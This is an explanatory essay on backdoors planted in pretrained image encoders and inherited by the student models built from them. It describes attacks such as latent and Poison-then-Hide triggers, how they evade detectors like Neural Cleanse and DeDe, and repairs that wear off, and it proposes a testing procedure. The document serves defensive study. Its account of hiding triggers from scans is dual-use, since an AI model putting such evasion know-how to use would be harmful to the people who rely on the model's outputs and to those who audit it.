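Some backdoors can be built so that a tester who can feed images to the model but can't look inside it has no feasible way to find even one input that reveals them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only if the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the attacker can produce. Someone who inspects the network might still notice the part that checks signatures.

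With some backdoors, no efficient test can distinguish the tampered model from an untampered one, even given the full network and its training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. These constructions apply to simple models with a layer of random weights, not to the deep networks people usually download as teachers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to networks that the supplier has rewritten to hide how they work.

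The theory rules out a general test that could certify any teacher as free of every possible backdoor, but it does not prove that the 2019 backdoor is undetectable. The attacker creates that backdoor through ordinary training, which pulls the features of triggered images together in a way that a test might detect.

A user might instead try to remove a backdoor without finding it first. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) shows that this is possible under strong assumptions about how the correct labels depend on the inputs. Attempts to remove backdoors from real teachers have been less successful. Jin and colleagues deleted the least active parts of their concealed encoders, and the attack still succeeded 60.46% of the time after full fine-tuning, down from 87.05%. Retraining the encoders to imitate a clean one cut the final success rate to 19.93%, but a user who has a clean encoder would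 do better to build on it directly.

### What a certificate can claim

A certificate for a teacher should identify the file by its checksum and name the tests, the layers examined and the pictures used. It should give the scores as well as the verdict, because a DECREE score of 0.11 is much less reassuring than one of 0.5. If the auditor trained trial students, the certificate should list their classes and how many layers the training changed.

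The auditor should also report how often the tests catch known backdoors. To measure this, the auditor can plant latent backdoors in copies of an honest teacher with the same architecture and run the same tests on them. If the tests find all 20 of 20 planted backdoors, they could still miss up to about 14% of backdoors of that kind, at 95% confidence. Without such a trial, a pass may only mean that the tests don't work on this type of network.

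An evaluator should certify only that these tests found no sign of certain kinds of backdoor in this file. The evaluator should not call the teacher "free of backdoors" or promise that every student built from it will be safe. The certificate also does not cover tampering with the student's own data, or attacks that need only a clean teacher's public weights.

A host's certificate would give the finance company little assurance unless the host had happened to test the finance director's face, so the company would have to run that test itself.

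## Testing and repairing the finished student

The finance company's teacher has no label for the finance director, but its student does. If the teacher carried a latent backdoor aimed at the director, training the student has probably activated it. The company can therefore look for a pattern that makes the student identify other people as the director. It can also use its own labelled photographs to test the exact model it plans to use.

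These advantages make it better to test the student than the teacher, but the test is still unreliable. Most methods researchers have tried on students with active backdoors either missed the backdoor or weakened it but made the student much less accurate. Some repairs also lost their effect when the student trained further.

### The 2019 tests

Yao and colleagues tried three existing defences on their 65-person face student, on which the attack had worked every time.

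Yao and colleagues started with Neural Cleanse, which looks for a label that an unusually small pattern can produce. It recovered a pattern very different from the real trigger. They suspect that it failed because it searches for a link between pixels and the final label, while the attacker's changes stop at an internal layer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the finished student's upper layers connect those internal features to the target's label. The real trigger therefore does produce the label, and the search could in principle find it.

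Neural Cleanse can flag a tampered model even when the pattern it recovers looks quite unlike the real trigger, so a mismatch doesn't prove that it missed the backdoor. A user would need to know whether the target's label stood out from the other 64, but Yao and colleagues don't report this. The mismatch matters more for repair, because a student that learns to ignore the wrong pattern may still respond to the real trigger.

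Fine-Pruning deletes the neurons that clean pictures activate least, on the assumption that a backdoor relies on neurons ordinary pictures don't need. The user then trains the model on clean pictures to recover its accuracy. In the face student, the attack's success rate began to fall only after Fine-Pruning had deleted 25% of the neurons, and clean accuracy ended below 11.5%. However, the figure in the caption to the same result is a reduction of 11%, so the real loss may have been much smaller. The method probably works badly here because the trigger imitates the target's features and so uses neurons that real photographs of the target also activate.

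Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours before the picture reaches the student, which can break up the trigger's colours. It lowered the attack's success rate faster than it lowered clean accuracy. But blurring strong enough to push the success rate below 20% also reduced accuracy from 91.8% without blurring to below 65%. An attacker who expected this defence could probably allow for it when computing the trigger.

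All of these results come from a single face-recognition task.

### Repairs that wear off

The newer attack, Poison-then-Hide, was even harder to find with Neural Cleanse. Jin and colleagues scanned five ResNet-50 students that sorted aerial photographs into 45 classes and had an attack success rate of 87.05%. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five students, but the real target, "parking lot", was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious. A user who repaired those classes would have left the backdoor in place. DECREE, the detector for encoders, flagged none of the five students.

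Jin and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor without finding it first. They measured each repair twice, once immediately and once after more training on clean pictures:

| Repair | Attack success just after repair | Clean accuracy just after repair | Attack success after further training | Clean accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 20.13% | 61.69% | 47.63% | 92.38% |
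| MIMIC, clean reference model | 0.33% | Not reported | 6.70% | Not reported |
| MIMIC, pruned reference model | 2.89% | Not reported | 25.06% | Not reported |
| MARTINI | 99.85% | 61.97% | 81.50% | 91.83% |

Pruning removed the least active 20% of channels (groups of neurons that respond to the same visual pattern) in the later layers. This made the student less accurate overall, so attack success may have fallen partly because the student no longer recognised parking lots well. Further training restored the student's accuracy, but also more than half of the attack's original success.

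*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIMIC, a form of knowledge distillation in which a network with random starting weights learns from the suspect encoder. The method estimates which layers hold the most useful knowledge and concentrates on copying those. The new network inherits none of the suspect weights, and the user doesn't need a clean encoder. Jin and colleagues instead used a separate reference model to clean the suspect one, so their results are weak evidence of how well the original design would work.

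The 0.33% for MIMIC is suspiciously low. A student that ignored the trigger and classified everything correctly would score about 2.2%, because about one test picture in 45 shows a parking lot. The repaired model therefore rarely answered "parking lot" even when that was the right answer, probably because its output layer no longer fitted the layers below.

After further training, the attack success rate was 6.70% for the version repaired with a clean reference, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 12%. That range includes 2.2%, so the repair may have removed the backdoor completely. With the pruned reference, which is more realistic for someone who has only a suspect model, the attack success rate rose back to 25.06%.

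MARTINI, from *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks via Trigger Reconstruction and Model Hardening* (2026), reconstructs pictures that set off the backdoor and retrains the model on them with their correct labels. Here it lowered accuracy by about 30 points and had no effect on the attack. Jin and colleagues describe the model as a fine-tuned student, but its scores before the repair (92.21% accuracy and 99.51% attack success) exactly match those of the poisoned encoder before the attacker concealed the backdoor. They may have repaired that encoder by mistake, so the result is weak evidence about finished students.

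### Checking each picture instead

A user can also leave the student unchanged and try to reject triggered pictures. In *DeDe* (2024), Hou, Li and Duanyi Yao (not the Yao of the 2019 attack) train a second network, a decoder, to rebuild a picture from its features and a few small pieces of the original. If a trigger gives a picture of a cat the features of an aeroplane, the rebuilt picture should look wrong, and the system can reject the original.

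Jin and colleagues found that DeDe cut the attack's success rate on ResNet-50 students from 87.05% to 17.68%, but it did so by rejecting most pictures, including 79% of clean ones. If the 17.68% counts rejected pictures as failed attacks, DeDe let through about 18.5% of triggered pictures and 21.2% of clean ones, so it could hardly tell the two apart. The attack worked on 95.56% of the triggered pictures that got through. On CLIP students, DeDe rejected 89% of clean pictures.

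An evaluation of a filter like this should measure the share of ordinary pictures it rejects. The operator of a payment system would soon switch off a filter that rejected four out of five genuine selfies.

### CLIP-Inspector

One method, *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026), did detect Poison-then-Hide and repair the model. It looks for a faint pattern over the whole picture instead of a small patch. Jindal, Anand and colleagues argue that methods designed for small triggers tend to push a few pixels to extreme values, which can't reproduce a faint pattern.

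For each class $c$, CLIP-Inspector takes about 1,000 pictures that belong to none of the classes and looks for the pattern $\delta$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\Big[z_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}z_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

where $z_c$ is the model's score for class $c$, and $\delta$ may change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The search tries to make class $c$ beat its strongest rival by as much as possible. The method then compares the classes. A class looks suspicious if its pattern has an unusually high success rate and the search for it went unusually well. CLIP-Inspector combines the two measures into one score per class, and flags the model if the highest score is at least 2 standard deviations above the mean.

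Jindal and colleagues tested the detection method on 50 CLIP models, 40 of which had a backdoor. It classified 47 correctly, missed two backdoors and raised one false alarm. It also identified the right target class in 37 of the 40 backdoored models. The researchers attribute the mistakes to tasks whose classes are hard to tell apart, such as types of aircraft. To repair a model, they retrained it on pictures with the recovered pattern and the correct labels. This cut the mean attack success rate from 84.37% to 6.10% and left accuracy on clean pictures almost unchanged.

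CLIP-Inspector also reliably detected the backdoor when the attacker knew about the method and trained the model to respond only to the exact trigger. This attempt to hide the backdoor reduced the attack's success rate from 98.48% to 64.35%.

For those 50 models, a dishonest service had trained a small extra network that adjusts CLIP's text descriptions of the classes and left the image encoder alone, so the models were not students of a tampered teacher. In a separate test, Jindal and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning the image encoder with three trigger patterns, and the method again distinguished clean models from tampered ones.

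Jin and colleagues adapted CLIP-Inspector to their own attack. It flagged all five CLIP models they tested, and the repair cut attack success to 2.15% with a clean accuracy of 95.07%. The models were almost certainly finished students, because that accuracy is close to the 95.10% that finished students scored before any repair.

The 2.15% is much more convincing than MIMIC's 0.33%, because it is about what a healthy student would score. The recovered patterns must have had an effect similar enough to the real trigger's for the repair to work on both.

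However, Jin and colleagues don't report what happened when the repaired students trained further, so nobody knows whether this repair lasts. They also don't report how many clean CLIP students the method flagged. Neither group tried the method on the 2019 latent backdoor, whose trigger is a small patch that can contain any colours.

Another approach is to search the features instead of the pixels. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes a method that estimates the change a trigger causes in a model's features, and flags a class if an unusually small change is enough to reach it. This may not work well against a latent backdoor, because the trigger moves a stranger's features to where the target's genuine photographs lie, which need not be a small change.

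### Measuring what the trigger adds

A tester who has a candidate pattern still needs the right measure of how well it works. Suppose a hospital tests a student on 1,000 pictures, half of which show tumours, and fears that an attacker wants the answer "no tumour". Without a trigger, the student gives that answer for 490 of the healthy pictures and, wrongly, for 10 of the tumours. Now compare two patterns, neither of which affects the pictures already labelled "no tumour":

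| Pattern | Tumour pictures changed to "no tumour" | Attack success rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Nearly useless | 10 | 51% | 2% |
| Dangerous | 350 | 85% | 70% |

The nearly useless pattern has an attack success rate of 51% because half the pictures already belonged to the target class. The flip rate shows the pattern's real effect, since it divides the 10 changed answers by the 500 tumour pictures to give 2%. If a repair turned the dangerous pattern into the useless one, the attack success rate would fall from 85% to 51%, and the repair would look half finished. In a screening programme where 95% of the pictures are healthy, even a pattern that did nothing would have an attack success rate of about 95%.

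The usual way of flagging a model also fails on two-class students. Neural Cleanse and CLIP-Inspector both look for a class that differs from the majority, but with two classes there is no majority. Each class is equally far from the midpoint, which limits CLIP-Inspector's highest score to 1 and Neural Cleanse's index to $1/1.4826\approx0.67$. Both methods need a value of about 2 to flag a model, so they would pass every two-class student, including those with dangerous backdoors.

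CLIP-Inspector may wrongly flag clean students that have many classes. If the scores of 50 classes followed a bell curve, the highest would exceed the threshold of 2 in about two-thirds of clean models. In Jindal and colleagues' tests, it flagged only one of the ten clean models, but false alarms could be more common elsewhere. The researchers recommend adjusting the threshold using a few clean and tampered models.

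### A test procedure

Both problems with thresholds have the same remedy, which is to compare the suspect student with another student that learned the same task. The whole test then has five steps:

1. Train a comparison student from an independent teacher, on the same pictures.
2. Scan every class of both students.
3. If the suspect student looks worse, replace it or repair it.
4. Train the repaired student further on clean pictures.
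5. Scan it again from the beginning.

The comparison student should be trained from a different publisher's teacher, one that isn't a renamed or adapted copy of the suspect teacher, since a copy might carry the same backdoor. The scores are easier to compare if both teachers have the same architecture. The tester can also use the comparison student's accuracy as a baseline, which would have exposed the loss of more than five points in the 2019 face experiment.

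The comparison matters most when a scan finds a possible trigger. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, point out that current methods for recovering triggers can't guarantee that a pattern is more than an adversarial perturbation, a change that would fool the model even if nobody had tampered with it. Suppose the smallest patch that makes the suspect student identify strangers as the finance director covers 0.5% of the picture, while the comparison student requires a patch covering 6%. If the patches for every other employee cover about 6% in both students, that would be strong evidence of a backdoor. If the director's patch covered only 0.5% in both, the cause would probably be something about the director's photographs, although an attacker could still exploit it.

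The tester should scan the student for small patches of any colour, like the 2019 trigger, and for faint patterns across the whole picture, like the 2026 trigger. The test pictures should not overlap with the training pictures, and they should include people or objects from outside the student's classes, since the attacker may be a stranger. A CLIP-Inspector scan of 50 classes takes less than an hour on one data-centre graphics processor, so most companies can afford to scan every employee's class.

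By this point, the company has a second student that doesn't depend on the suspect teacher. If a scan finds nothing unusual in it and it is accurate enough, the company should use it and discard the suspect student. Repair makes sense mainly when the second student is much less accurate. The best-supported method is to retrain the suspect student on correctly labeled pictures that contain the recovered trigger pattern, as CLIP-Inspector does, but the evidence for it comes only from CLIP models.

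The attack's success rate may be low just after a repair but rise again with further training, as the pruned students showed. The company should therefore train the repaired student on clean pictures until its accuracy stops improving, then scan it again and measure the attack's success rate. It should repeat these steps after every later update.

Jin and colleagues could measure the rebound directly because they had the real trigger, but the company has only the pattern its scan recovered. Testing that pattern again proves little, since the repair trained the student to ignore it. The company needs to run a new search for every class, starting from new random patterns.

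Developers often compress a finished model by storing its weights with fewer digits (quantisation) or by pruning it. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that stay dormant until one of these operations activates them. The company should therefore repeat the scan on the compressed version it will install.

### What a clean result leaves open

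The student may still have a backdoor even if the scan finds nothing. Neural Cleanse failed to identify the right class in any of Jin and colleagues' five students. As with tests of a teacher, the company can measure how sensitive the scan is by planting a backdoor, in this case by planting it in a copy of the teacher, training a student from that copy and running the whole procedure on the student. Because the company has the real trigger, it can also measure whether a repair lasts.

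The scan also looks only for certain kinds of pattern. Jindal and colleagues have not tested their method on triggers that depend on what a picture shows, such as a particular object. Yao found that Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning and two other defences performed worse than expected against physical triggers such as sunglasses, though in those experiments the attacker had poisoned the student's own training data.

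A clean result also doesn't rule out backdoors for classes that the student doesn't have yet, as Yao's scan of a student without the target class illustrates. At the finance company, a latent backdoor targeting a new employee who can approve payments may have been in the teacher from the start. The company should scan the student again each time it adds such an employee, before the new label can be used to approve payments.
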